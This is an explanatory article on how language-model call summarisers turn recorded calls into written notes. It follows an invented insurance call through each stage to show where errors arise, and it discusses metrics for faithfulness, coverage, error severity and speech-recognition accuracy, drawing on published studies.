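# Drift in deployed language-model call summarisers and how to monitor it against source recordings

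## How a recorded call becomes a written summary

A call summariser turns a recorded conversation, usually a telephone call, into a short written account. Banks, insurers, clinics and public bodies use call summarisers to replace the notes staff would otherwise type during or after a call. The survey *Summarizing Speech* (Retkowski, Züfle and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a speech-recognition program converts the sound into a text transcript and a second program condenses it. The second program is now usually a large language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to produce new text in response to written instructions. The term "call summariser" covers the whole process, not just the language model, because errors can enter at any stage.

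Insurers are adopting generative AI quickly, though figures for call summaries alone are hard to find. EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds used generative AI, but most were still experimenting with it. At the British motor insurance group Markerstudy, about 300 claims handlers have used an application that summarises their calls, saving about four minutes per call, according to *Markerstudy Group embraces AI to drive contact centre innovation and excellence*, an undated account by Microsoft, whose engineers worked on the application. In a customer story from its supplier Google Cloud, a manager at the Canadian insurer Definity reports a saving of three and a half minutes per call on more than 500 calls a day. Both accounts come from companies that sell the software, and neither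 includes figures for errors in the summaries.

*Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA) Agent Copilot* (2025) follows a call to New Zealand's public accident insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), from the first ring to the note in the claim file. ACC planned to give Agent Copilot to 30 contact-centre staff, then to about 300, then to other teams. It wrote the assessment before that rollout, so the document is evidence of the tool's design but not of its results.

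### AUTOSUMM at NatWest

The best-documented system in this group is NatWest's call summariser, described in *AUTOSUMM* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025). It handles about 12,000 conversations a month between customers and financial advisers in one area of the bank's business, and delivers summaries to more than 300 advisers. All seven authors work for NatWest, so the quality figures are the bank's assessment of its own system. The paper is more useful for its description of the system's parts and how they fit together.

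A workshop with advisers produced six themes that every summary must cover: actions (what the client asked for and what the adviser promised), hard facts such as the client's tolerance for risk, soft facts about the client's personal situation, queries and their status, financial objectives, and portfolio positions. The summary is a bulleted list, must reach the adviser within an hour, and has a word limit that depends on the call's length.

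| Length of call | Share of calls | Typical transcript | Expected summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 minutes | 82% | 1,100 words | 100–150 words |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 14% | 3,500 words | 250–500 words |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 3% | 6,600 words | 500–600 words |
| Over 60 minutes | 1% | 12,000 words | 600–750 words |

A summary is therefore between a seventh and an eleventh of the length of the transcript for a short call, and between a sixteenth and a twentieth for a call of more than an hour, so it has to leave out most of what people say.

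NatWest launched the system on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI. The paper lists deprecation dates for three versions of that model, from September 2024 to February 2025, so all three had been deprecated by the time the paper appeared in July 2025. The bank needs to repeat any measurements it made with the model on a successor. The components around the model are less dated, and most call summarisers need something like them.

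### One call, stage by stage

This section follows a single call through each stage. The call and the insurer are both invented. On a Tuesday morning, Ruth Hale rings the insurer to report that a storm on Sunday night tore about fifteen tiles off her roof and that rain has come through a bedroom ceiling. She talks to a claims handler for twelve minutes.

The recording has a gap. Hale also owes an instalment of her premium, and the handler pauses the recording while she reads out her card number, then restarts it half a minute late. In that half minute the handler promises that the insurer will pay up to £300 for a tarpaulin. No later stage can recover the promise from the audio. Real recordings have such gaps too. Callers to the contact centre of the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing can have the recording paused or stopped at any time (*Privacy Notice*, 2026). ACC does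 not transcribe or summarise calls on its lines for sensitive claims.

Speech recognition comes next. The program transcribes "fifteen tiles" as "fifty tiles", a common kind of error on a bad line. It also loses the tone of voice. When the handler says that nobody can come before Friday, Hale answers "Oh, lovely", and the transcript keeps the words without the sarcasm. Retkowski and colleagues note that intonation, rhythm and emphasis carry meaning and often disappear at this point, and that background noise and overlapping speech cause further problems. Some of these problems can be prevented, for example when ACC's administrators give the transcription software a dictionary of the organisation's own terms and their alternative spellings.

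The transcript then needs speaker labels. When the handler asks, "So the roof was in good repair before Sunday?", Hale hesitates. If the software attaches the handler's words to Hale, the file may record that the customer described her roof as sound, which is important if her policy excludes wear and tear. AUTOSUMM instructs the language model to correct doubtful labels. This will often help, but the model has only the text, so a plausible correction can be wrong.

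Many organisations protect privacy by removing personal data from the transcript before it reaches the language model, but this can make the summary less accurate. AUTOSUMM replaces the names of customers and staff and puts them back afterwards. Hale's call contains two Hales, Ruth and her mother Joan, who sleeps in the damp bedroom. If the program swaps both names for the same placeholder, the summary may confuse the woman who owns the house with the one who needs somewhere to stay. ACC's software can redact names and card details automatically, but ACC left that function off for transcripts and summaries so that the record on the claim would be accurate.

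The language model receives the transcript with a prompt, a standing written instruction that sets in advance what counts as important. Hale's insurer asks for the cause of the damage, its date, its extent and the agreed next steps, in no more than 120 words. Hale mentions that her mother depends on an electric breathing machine and that the power has failed twice since Sunday. The summary leaves this out because it fits none of the four headings, although a person taking notes would probably have underlined it. Required headings can also cause errors. During NatWest's pilot with ten advisers, some summaries included the phrase "No Financial Information Present" even though the expected content was there. This happened mostly after conversations where nobody had mentioned a sum of money. The team changed the prompt to get rid of the phrase.

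The language model then writes a summary of the transcript. Older summarisers mainly copied selected sentences, but current ones rephrase, which can change the meaning even when the transcript is perfect. The handler told Hale that an assessor "might get out to you on Friday, if the road's open", but the summary reads "Assessor will visit on Friday." When a transcript is too long or changes subject sharply, AUTOSUMM cuts it into segments, summarises each one and merges the results, so a customer's correction in the fiftieth minute may be in a different segment from the remark it corrects. NatWest found that very short calls produced poorer summaries and more hallucinations (statements with no basis in the conversation), so it now excludes transcripts of fewer than 50 words and calls of under three minutes. When the language model is unavailable, an older program sorts the speakers' own sentences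 under the themes instead, so one customer's file can contain two different kinds of summary.

The handler must now approve the draft. At ACC, staff check the summary straight after the call, edit it where necessary and upload it to the customer's record. Hale's handler corrects the name of her street and, remembering the tarpaulin, adds the £300, which is true but isn't in the recording. The handler leaves the fifty tiles unchanged because that is a plausible number to lose in a storm. There is little time for this review. Definity's staff used to spend three to five minutes writing up a call. If the whole saving of three and a half minutes came out of that work, at most a minute and a half remains for reading and correcting. ACC's own assessment lists staff complacency as a risk, which it addresses with training and a random check of at least two calls per staff member each month.

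Finally, the approved summary goes into the customer's file, where it can outlast the recording and transcript behind it. When the call ends, ACC discards the transcript that the tool used for the summary. It deletes the tool's own copy of the summary after 10 days, and the recording and full transcript after 90 days. ACC keeps the note on the claim for 75 years after its last use. NatWest keeps more records. It saves the transcript alongside the summary and logs the model version, the prompt variant and the edit history. An investigator can use those records to tell whether the model or the adviser introduced a mistake.

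### Who reads the summary, and who hears the call

The first person to read a call summary is usually a colleague of the handler who took the call. When Hale rings again on Friday, someone else answers and can read her file instead of asking her to repeat her story. Sparing customers that repetition is a large part of the appeal. The Australian insurer Suncorp gives the same reason for a related tool, which summarises the state of a whole claim for the manager in charge of it and has produced about 1.8 million summaries. Another insurer, Hollard, has piloted a tool that condenses lengthy claim notes for staff, as Libatique reports in *Hollard tests AI to streamline consultants’ claims file reviews*. Where one of those notes began as a machine's summary of a call, the reader gets a summary of a summary. A detail such as the fifty tiles would then have been condensed twice without anyone checking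 it against the recording of Hale's call.

Claim handlers also act on what they read. A handler who reads that fifty tiles are missing, rather than fifteen, may choose a different contractor and set aside more money. NatWest does not use AUTOSUMM's output for decisions or product recommendations, but an insurer that files summaries with its claims will find it hard to keep them out of decisions. Complaints teams can use summaries too, and Markerstudy lists more effective work by its complaints team among the benefits of its application. Managers are interested in the calls as a whole rather than in any single call. The New Zealand insurer Tower (2026) now transcribes every sales, service and claims call as it happens, and Wright (2026) reports in *Tower's AI playbook* that the system is building up data to inform decisions about products and service. If Hale's insurer counted vulnerable customers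 from its summaries, it would leave her mother out of the total.

Few of these readers ever listen to the call. Hale's summary takes half a minute to read, while the recording lasts twelve minutes. Many of them also lack access, since ACC lets staff hear only their own calls and team leaders hear their teams' calls for quality checks. The recording is no longer available after 90 days. If a customer disputes a summary after that, ACC has no record to check it against, unless the staff member remembers the conversation. Of the twelve privacy risks in ACC's assessment, this is the only one that ACC still rates as high after all its controls.

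People go back to the recording mainly when there is a formal dispute. In *DRN 5958487*, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial firms in Britain, considered a customer's complaint about adding a second car to a policy with the insurer Admiral, and it had the wording of the calls. The customer asked how much would be payable in total for both cars, and the call handler answered about £877. The ombudsman took that figure to be the remaining premium on the first car plus about three months' premium on the second, and thought the customer had wanted the total for a year. A summary that read "customer told total of £877" would have matched the words but left out the misunderstanding. Ombudsmen do not always get the audio. In *DRN 5781703*, the ombudsman asked Aviva for call recordings, received no response, and issued a provisional decision in November 2025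 without them.

### An invented insurer

Published accounts give no complete set of error rates by type of call, so from here on the worked example is Hale's insurer, with invented figures. The insurer takes 10,000 calls in an ordinary week. Most are routine calls about changes of address, payments or renewals. A quarter are about ordinary claims, such as a dented car or a burst pipe, and one in twenty is about storm damage. A summary is defective if it contains at least one serious error, whether an unsupported statement, a distortion or an important omission. The summary of Hale's call has several. Storm calls have the highest rate of defective summaries because callers are upset, lines are poor and the damage takes time to explain.

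| Type of call | Share of summaries that are defective | Calls in an ordinary week | Defective summaries in an ordinary week | Calls in a storm week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2% | 7,000 | 140 | 8,000 |
| Ordinary claim | 6% | 2,500 | 150 | 4,000 |
| Storm claim | 12% | 500 | 60 | 8,000 |
| All calls | 3.5% (ordinary week) | 10,000 | 350 | 20,000 |

The overall rate of 3.5% is 350 defective summaries out of 10,000. A real insurer would not know any of these percentages and would have to estimate them by checking a small share of its calls. This example uses invented percentages so that the results of an estimation method can be compared with the true values. In a storm week, the number of calls doubles and storm claims rise from 500 to 8,000, while the transcription software, prompt and language model stay the same.

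## What it means for a summary to be faithful to a call

A summary is faithful to a call if what people said in the call supports every statement in it. A statement is one assertion that a person can check separately, so "the visit has moved to Monday and the road is closed" contains two. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, set out definitions for written texts that also work for calls. If D is the source and s is a statement, there are three possibilities:

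- The source supports the statement: s follows from D, or D ⊨ s in logical notation.
- The source contradicts the statement: the opposite of s follows from D, or D ⊨ ¬s.
- The source does not mention it: neither s nor its opposite follows from D.

A call can support a statement in its summary without containing the same words. If a customer mentions two nights in a hotel at £95 a night, the call supports a total of £190. But if she mentions only "Sunday's storm" and the summary gives the storm's official name, a reader needs outside knowledge to confirm it. Ding and colleagues put such statements in a separate category because people marking summaries otherwise disagree about them. Their example is a sentence about a golfer's wins in the Masters Tournament, based on an article that mentions only his green jackets. Anyone who follows golf would accept the sentence, but other readers might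 not. Two graduate students marked 2,044 sentences from 412 machine-written summaries. The source supported 74% of the sentences, about 15% contradicted it or had no basis in it, and 9% depended on outside knowledge. The strict reading is safer for a company's records, so the storm's name counts as not mentioned, even though the error is harmless.

### Two ratios

Suppose that Ruth Hale, the customer with the damaged roof, rings the insurer again on Friday. The assessor has not come because the road is closed, and the handler moves the visit to Monday morning. Hale says a roofer nailed a sheet over the hole on Wednesday, but rain still gets in at one corner. Her mother Joan has gone to a hotel at £95 a night, and the handler promises to ring back by five o'clock to say whether the policy covers it. When the handler asks whether the insurer may give Hale's number to a repair firm, she answers,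 "No, I don't consent." The summary of this call contains five statements.

| Statement in the summary | What the call contains | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor did not come | The same | Supported |
| The visit is now on Monday morning | The same | Supported |
| Joan Hale's hotel costs £95 a night | The same | Supported |
| A roofer has stopped the leak | Rain still gets in at one corner | Contradicted |
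| The customer was satisfied with the outcome | Nothing about this | Not mentioned |

The first ratio, faithfulness, is the number of supported statements divided by the number of all statements. Here it is 3/5, or 60%.

The second ratio, coverage, is the share of the call's important facts that the summary contains. The insurer lists five: the new date, the state of the roof, the hotel and its price, the promise to ring back, and the refusal of consent. The summary has the date and the hotel, so coverage is 2/5, or 40%.

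*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two ratios but counts whole sentences when measuring faithfulness, which can change the score. If the summariser had put the hotel and the roofer in one sentence, that whole sentence would count as wrong and the score would be 2/4, or 50%. The ratio is also a poor guide to how many summaries contain no errors. If every summary has ten statements, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, only about 60% of summaries will be free of errors (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

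Faithfulness and coverage can change independently. "A customer rang about her roof" is 100% faithful but covers none of the five facts. A copy of the whole transcript would score 100% on both, so coverage means little without a limit on length. In *SAUCE*, Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write 200-word English summaries of telephone conversations in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian. It worked first from accurate translations and then from the output of speech-recognition and translation software. With the software's output, coverage fell by nearly half because the summaries became more generic. Faithfulness stayed above 90%, so an organisation that tracked only faithfulness would have noticed very little.

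A weakness of coverage is that somebody has to decide what is important. When Sung and colleagues asked a language model for every fact in a ten-minute recording, it often listed more than 100. They instead asked for the 20 most important, repeating the request five times because the answers varied. The choice of rule can change the result substantially. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, had annotators mark 192 summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. About 30% of the summaries skipped at least one speaker's turn, but 73% left out at least one detail.

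Song and colleagues think people are best placed to write the list, since they know the priorities of their field. It also helps to settle the list before anyone starts marking. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meetings, used a human-written minute to define what was worth recording, and two annotators then agreed on 91% of their completeness judgements. A list can still have the same gaps as the prompt. If Hale's insurer took its list from the four headings in its prompt, Tuesday's summary could score full marks without mentioning her mother's breathing machine.

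### Truth, proportion and usefulness

A faithful summary can contain false information. Suppose Hale tells the handler that her policy pays hotel bills without limit, when in fact the limit is £1,000. "Customer believes her policy covers hotels without limit" is faithful, and it warns the next handler about a misunderstanding. "Policy covers hotels without limit" states her mistake as fact. Ramnath and colleagues call this viewpoint distortion and found it in 21% of their summaries. They accept it when little is at stake, but not in a call between, say, a client and a bank. An insurer should count it as an error, because handlers act on the file. Substituting the correct limit would be no better, because the file would then omit what Hale believed.

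A true statement can also lack support in the recording. The handler added the £300 for a tarpaulin to Tuesday's summary. This addition is faithful to the call, but the recording has a gap at that point, so anyone with only the recording would mark it as not mentioned.

A summary can be correct and complete but still give the wrong impression by overstating or understating parts of the call. *Spot the BlindSpots* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2025) gives an example from a call in which a customer was unhappy about a problem and then pleased with the solution. The summary made the complaint sound stronger and the approval sound neutral. A manager who read hundreds of such summaries would think customers were angrier than they were.

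Usefulness also differs from faithfulness, because it depends on what the reader needs. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), a language model rated 103 summaries on several qualities. Helpfulness correlated more strongly with completeness (0.61, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with faithfulness (0.34). Part of this difference may arise because only 23 faithfulness scores fell below the maximum, which left little variation to correlate. Still, handlers' reports that summaries are helpful are weak evidence that the summaries are faithful.

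### Hard cases

Early in Friday's call, Hale is tired of waiting and asks to cancel her claim. Three minutes later she changes her mind. "Customer asked to cancel her claim" matches her words, but a reader will wrongly take it to mean that she still wants to cancel. Annotators therefore need to judge each statement against the whole call. Sung and colleagues' automatic method compares a statement with five lines of conversation at a time and accepts it if any passage matches well enough, so it would probably accept this statement. The summary should report both the request and its withdrawal, or omit both if neither matters to the claim.

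Reasonable inferences are harder to judge. Suppose the summary reads "Joan Hale moved out because of the damp", but nobody in the call gave a reason. Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, call this a circumstantial inference, meaning that the conversation makes the statement plausible but doesn't directly support it. In one of their examples, two people discuss who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and the summary calls him "their son". Such inferences made up about 38% of the errors by the two language models they studied, compared with 1% of the errors by BART, an older and smaller summariser. How much these inferences matter depends on the setting. It is usually harmless to guess that two speakers are related, but not to guess that a patient has diabetes because the call mentioned blood sugar.

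Published marking rules differ on this case. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026) allows a reasonable inference that follows naturally from the transcript. *Averaging Bias* (2026) rejects unsupported inferences and requires the marker to fail a sentence when in doubt. The sentence about Joan could pass under the first rule but would fail under the second, so an insurer that switched rules would see its error rate change even if the summaries stayed the same.

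People make such inferences too. Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*, asked three experienced doctors to rate notes of four simulated consultations without knowing who or what had written them. The raters marked some of the human doctors' inferences as hallucinations. One doctor, for example, had recorded a plan for a liver function test after saying only "let's get some blood tests done". The raters agreed much less about which notes were free of hallucination (0.30, where 1 is full agreement) than about thoroughness (0.88). These figures are rough because there were only 20 notes, but they suggest that markers need a written rule about inference, with examples. The simplest rule is that a call summariser should label its inferences or leave them out.

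The roofer's sheet is a partial fix, but "A roofer has stopped the leak" presents it as a full one. The call contradicts this, since Hale said that rain still gets in. If she had said only that a roofer had visited, the statement would count as not mentioned. Either error could move her down the queue. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues point out that this kind of error also inflates a company's figures for problems solved on the first call.

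Leaving out Hale's "No, I don't consent" creates the opposite problem, a summary that is defective even though every statement in it may be true. Its faithfulness could still be 100%, and its coverage would fall by only one fact in five, the same loss as for leaving out the price of the hotel. But the insurer could then pass on her number against her wishes. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues note that very short turns often carry a legally binding decision. Such an omission can be detected only by checking the summary against a list of important facts, weighted by the seriousness of each.

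### BlindSpot

Mayilvaghanan and two colleagues ran the largest study of what summaries of customer calls leave out. They had 20 language models each summarise 2,500 real calls, averaging 37 minutes, from 12 fields including finance and healthcare. The transcripts are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the study. All three researchers did the work at Observe.AI, which sells software to contact centres, so they have a commercial interest in showing faults that ordinary quality scores miss.

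Their method, BlindSpot, compares the make-up of a call with the make-up of its summary on 15 dimensions:

- Content: types of entity (such as names, dates and sums of money), topics, solutions and repetition.
- Structure: position in the call, length of turn and order of events.
- Speakers: who spoke, and what the agent did.
- Style: complexity of language, hesitations and politeness.
- Feeling: sentiment, shifts in emotion and urgency.

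Each dimension has a set of labels, which for the speaker dimension are "agent" and "customer". GPT-4o labels every turn in the transcript, except on simpler dimensions, where an ordinary calculation assigns the labels. GPT-4o then splits the summary into single statements, which are labelled in the same way. A human annotator who checked 1,000 pairs of turns and statements agreed with about 94% of GPT-4o's labels.

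For a label c, let P(c) be the share of turns in the call that carry it and Q(c) the share of statements in the summary that carry it. Then, for each dimension:

fidelity gap = ½ × Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

coverage = labels found in both the call and the summary ÷ labels found in the call

The fidelity gap measures proportion, and 0 means that the summary has the same balance as the call. Suppose Hale and the handler each speak half the turns, but four of the five statements in the summary come from Hale. The gap is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.8| + |0.5 − 0.2|) = 0.3. Coverage is 100%, because both speakers appear. (The paper's abstract describes coverage as the percentage of labels omitted, but the formula gives the percentage kept.)

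Across all models and dimensions, the average gap was 0.27 and average coverage was 81%. The order of events had by far the largest gap, at 0.73. The paper concludes that models often rearrange events, but the labels for this dimension also include "omitted", so some of the gap may come from missing events. Summaries tended to give too much weight to negative feeling and the early part of the call, and too little to instructions and the agent's efforts to build rapport.

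The coverage figures should be read with caution because the main results and a more detailed appendix table differ on several dimensions, and the paper does not explain why.

| Dimension | Average coverage, main results | Average coverage, appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 98% | 96% |
| Position in the call | 98% | 98% |
| Urgency | 93% | 19% |
| Topic | 77% | 49% |
| Agent's actions | 67% | 43% |
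| Repetition | 62% | 62% |
| Type of entity | 54% | 54% |

The 54% figure for entity types is at least the same in both tables. The paper takes it to mean that summaries omit nearly half of all named entities, but the formula counts 11 types of entity, such as dates, places and sums of money. A summary that keeps one date out of six gets full credit for dates, so the loss of individual details could be greater.

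GPT-4o also rated the summaries as a whole from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and relevance. The paper gives an average of 4.64, which matches the average for 19 of the models, leaving out the weakest. Including that model lowers the average to 4.51. Both averages look much better than the entity coverage of 54%. Amazon's Nova Pro scored 4.85 but covered only 49% of entity types. Models with higher scores tended to have better coverage, but the correlation was moderate (0.48).

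Low coverage may simply be a result of summarising. The average summary was about one twenty-fourth the length of its transcript, while NatWest expects between an eleventh and a thirteenth for calls of 30 to 60 minutes. The prompts were also minimal, along the lines of "Summarize the following dialog", and didn't specify which details a contact centre needs. Across the models, coverage fell as summaries became shorter (a correlation of −0.62). Many of the missing labels are also better left out. Hale's email address is unnecessary in a note when the insurer already has it, and including every hesitation would make a summary worse.

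BlindSpot tested whether a long prompt listing what summaries usually miss would improve coverage in nine models. Coverage rose for all nine, by an average of 3.6 percentage points, but six produced much longer summaries and the judge's scores fell for every model. Foo and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in medicine, where the most thorough AI product did poorly on brevity. Three models in the BlindSpot test gained between 1.5 and 2.5 points in coverage without writing noticeably more, so some of the loss was avoidable.

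The coverage of 54% shows that a high overall score is a poor guide to which details have survived. It does not show that each summary omits about half of what it should contain, because coverage measures fault only when its denominator is a list of things the reader needs, such as the promise to ring Hale by five o'clock.

### Types of error and their severity

Ramnath and colleagues divide errors in conversation summaries into ten types. This table gives the types most relevant to an insurer, with invented examples from Hale's Friday call.

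| Type of error | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | "Customer was satisfied with the outcome" | A later complaint looks weaker |
| Changed meaning | "A roofer has stopped the leak" | Nobody treats the repair as urgent |
| Wrong link | "The assessor will ring by five" | The handler forgets to ring |
| Wrong speaker | "Handler reported that rain still gets in" | Little harm |
| Wrong order | "Joan moved out, and then the storm hit" | Doubt about whether the policy covers the hotel |
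| Omission | No mention of the refusal of consent | A repair firm gets Hale's number |

An error's type does not determine how much it matters, so organisations also rate severity. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, of an AI scribe, a program that drafts a doctor's note from the conversation with the patient. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used it for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them. They looked for omissions, hallucinations, bias against vulnerable patients, and "accidental inclusions" (things from the conversation that the note got wrong or should have left out). They rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk) by the harm it could do if uncorrected.

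| Kind of error | Notes affected | Notes with a rating of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Errors of the same type could be trivial or dangerous. Attributing a remark about dosage to a parent instead of the doctor was rated 0, while recording a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's was rated 2. Leaving out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed was rated 5.

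Taylor and colleagues combined the ratings into a score. Each of the four kinds of error contributes 1 − (0.2 × severity), so a perfect note scores 4. A note that could seriously harm a patient can therefore score the same as one that probably would not. For example, a note with one hallucination of severity 5 scores 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and a note with two errors of severity 2 and one of severity 1, each of a different kind, scores 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1 = 3. Only 11 notes scored below 3, although 19 contained an error rated 4 or 5.

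An alternative is to judge a summary by its worst error. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for programs that talk to callers, rates each kind of unfaithful behaviour by its effect on the user and takes the lowest rating as the result for the whole conversation. Hale's insurer applies the same principle by calling a summary defective if it has at least one serious error. It could define "serious" as anything that might change a payment, a safety decision, a promise or a customer's consent. The leak alone would then make the Friday summary defective, and the remark about a satisfied customer would hardly matter.

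The pilot also shows why omissions need to be measured separately. Of the 356 notes, 242 had a perfect score, so 114 had at least one error that counted towards the score. Hallucinations, accidental inclusions and bias can account for at most 78 of those (41 + 33 + 4). At least 36 notes, about a tenth of the total, therefore had omissions as their only error, and a reviewer who checked only the statements in the notes would have passed all of them. Omissions were also more common than hallucinations but less often dangerous (7 of 64, against 9 of 41), a difference that a single error total would hide.

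The true number of omissions may well be higher, because the doctors assessed notes of their own visits from memory, usually about four hours later, without checking a recording. Biro (2025) explains in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that a doctor can recognise a wrong statement on the page but has to recall a missing one. In Biro's test of two commercial scribes on scripted visits, omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. A call handler who approves a summary straight after a call has a fresher memory than those doctors, but colleagues who open the file later were not on the call, so they can't notice omissions from memory.

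## The recording and the transcript as sources for comparison

In Ruth Hale's first call, the speech-recognition program, or recogniser, transcribed "fifteen tiles" as "fifty tiles", and the language model copied the number into the summary. A reviewer who checks the summary against the transcript will miss the error because "fifty" appears in both, but a reviewer who plays the recording will catch it. If the language model had changed "fifty" to "fifteen" by a lucky guess, the summary would be right, but a check against the transcript would count it as wrong.

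| Statement in a summary of Tuesday's call | Checked against the transcript | Checked against the recording |
|---|---|---|
| About fifty tiles are missing | Supported | Contradicted |
| About fifteen tiles are missing | Contradicted | Supported |
| An assessor will visit on Friday | Not supported | Not supported |
| The insurer will pay up to £300 for a tarpaulin | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

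A reviewer can find the error about Friday using either the recording or the transcript, because the handler said only that an assessor "might" come. The reviewer can't check the £300 against either one, because the handler promised it while the recording was off.

The call summariser also produces the transcript, so comparing summaries with transcripts tests only the stages after speech recognition. Suppose 70 of the 350 defective summaries in the insurer's ordinary week are defective only because of transcription errors (an invented figure, like the others for this insurer). A perfect check against the transcripts would find the other 280 and put the defect rate at 2.8% instead of 3.5%. If transcription errors then spoiled twice as many summaries, the true rate would rise to 4.2%, but the check would still show 2.8%.

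Human approval doesn't necessarily close this gap. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) point out that when software also summarises the transcript, the person verifying the result may look only at the summary. Their example is Justice Transcribe, which transcribes and summarises probation meetings for the British Ministry of Justice. The ministry regularly publishes the number of meetings summarised and an estimate of the time saved, but no measure of accuracy.

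### What word error rate hides

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is its word error rate. A person writes a correct transcript, and a program lines it up word by word with the recogniser's output. The program counts substitutions (S, a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (D, a missing word) and insertions (I, an extra word), then divides by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

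word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Harrington and colleagues illustrate a weakness of word error rate with the sentence "I was at home". A recogniser might produce "He was at home", "I was home" or "I was not at home". Each version has one error for the four words spoken, a rate of 25%, but only "I was home" keeps the meaning. Word error rate also counts differences that do not matter, such as "going to" for "gonna", as errors.

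A longer call makes the problem worse. Suppose Hale's call had 1,100 words, like a typical short call at NatWest, including 25 names, sums and dates of one word each. A recogniser that got all 25 wrong and everything else right would have a word error rate of 2.3%. That would look excellent, because the best systems on a public leaderboard get about 2% of words wrong in read speech and 5–12% in spontaneous speech.

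Real transcription errors often fall on important words. Harrington and colleagues tested CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's widely used Whisper recogniser, on five-minute recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. The men spoke in a quiet room with microphones around their necks, which are better conditions than most telephone lines provide. Errors still made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most were substitutions, often of verbs and proper nouns, and most of the substitutions sounded like the original words but changed the meaning. A reader will notice substitutions that produce nonsense, but not a plausible one such as "gun" for "gum". Negations are just as vulnerable, and Rebecca Andrews, a physician quoted in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, warns that "do" and "don't" are hard to tell apart.

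Ordinary word error rate also ignores who is speaking. If the recogniser attributes to Hale the handler's words about the roof being in good repair, the rate does not change. Speaker labels need a separate measure, such as the share of speaking time that a program misses or attributes to the wrong person. In *Afrispeech-Dialog*, Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues (2025) tested three labelling programs on simulated conversations in African-accented English. The programs missed or misattributed 12–20% of speaking time in general conversations and 31–58% in medical ones, although only nine medical recordings had the timings needed for the test.

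*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether word error rate tracks harm. The study used 298 remarks by patients, some from real telephone calls after cataract surgery and some from mock consultations with a general practitioner. Two clinicians compared the correct wording of each remark with the machine transcript and judged whether the difference would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate correlated poorly with their ratings, and so did measures meant to capture similarity of meaning. For example, changing "there is some extra bleeding" to "there isn't some extra bleeding" hardly affects word error rate.

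Ellis and colleagues then adjusted a language model's instructions until it rated the errors much as the clinicians did, with 90% accuracy on 50 test examples. Several of the team work for Ufonia, which supplied the telephone calls. Their method needs a correct transcript, so an insurer could use it to compare recognisers on a test set but not to find errors in an ordinary call. A simpler safeguard is to report separate error rates for names, sums, dates, negations and speaker labels. In the example of the 25 names, sums and dates, their error rate would be 100%.

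### Words that nobody spoke

Recognisers can also invent text. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 speech-recognition models on audio from courtrooms, homes, meetings and other settings. One model turned "probably I had asthma" into "What about Erasmus?", and another turned a phrase about an "ocean jumper" into "Thank you." The language model GPT-4o mini compared each output with the correct words and labelled it as invented or not. The table gives the results for one model, Whisper large-v3.

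| Test audio | Word error rate | Clips with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Mock medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Supreme Court hearings | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| Speech in the home | 32.4% | 15.8% |

The consultations and the court hearings have almost the same word error rate, but the invention rate is more than three times as high in the hearings. The less the audio resembled the audiobooks, the more the invention rate rose, with a correlation of 0.91. An insurer's recogniser could therefore invent more if it suddenly has to process thousands of calls made outdoors in the wind after property damage. The percentages are rough, because GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator on only 60% of the examples in a validation test, while two humans agreed on 71%.

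As Atwany and colleagues recount, Koenecke and colleagues reported in *Careless Whisper* (2024) that Whisper invented text in about 1% of cases in speech recorded for research on aphasia, a language disorder. About 40% of those inventions contained violent or otherwise harmful content. Other researchers traced stock phrases such as "Thank you for watching" to the online videos in Whisper's training data, and found that audio without speech could trigger inventions. Customer calls can include such audio, for example hold music.

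A transcript rarely shows which words the recogniser produced from unclear audio. In the recordings from Bradford and Leicester, Harrington and colleagues found 69 passages they could not make out even after repeated listening. CrisperWhisper produced words for 57 of them (83%) and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap.

### How much of this reaches the summary

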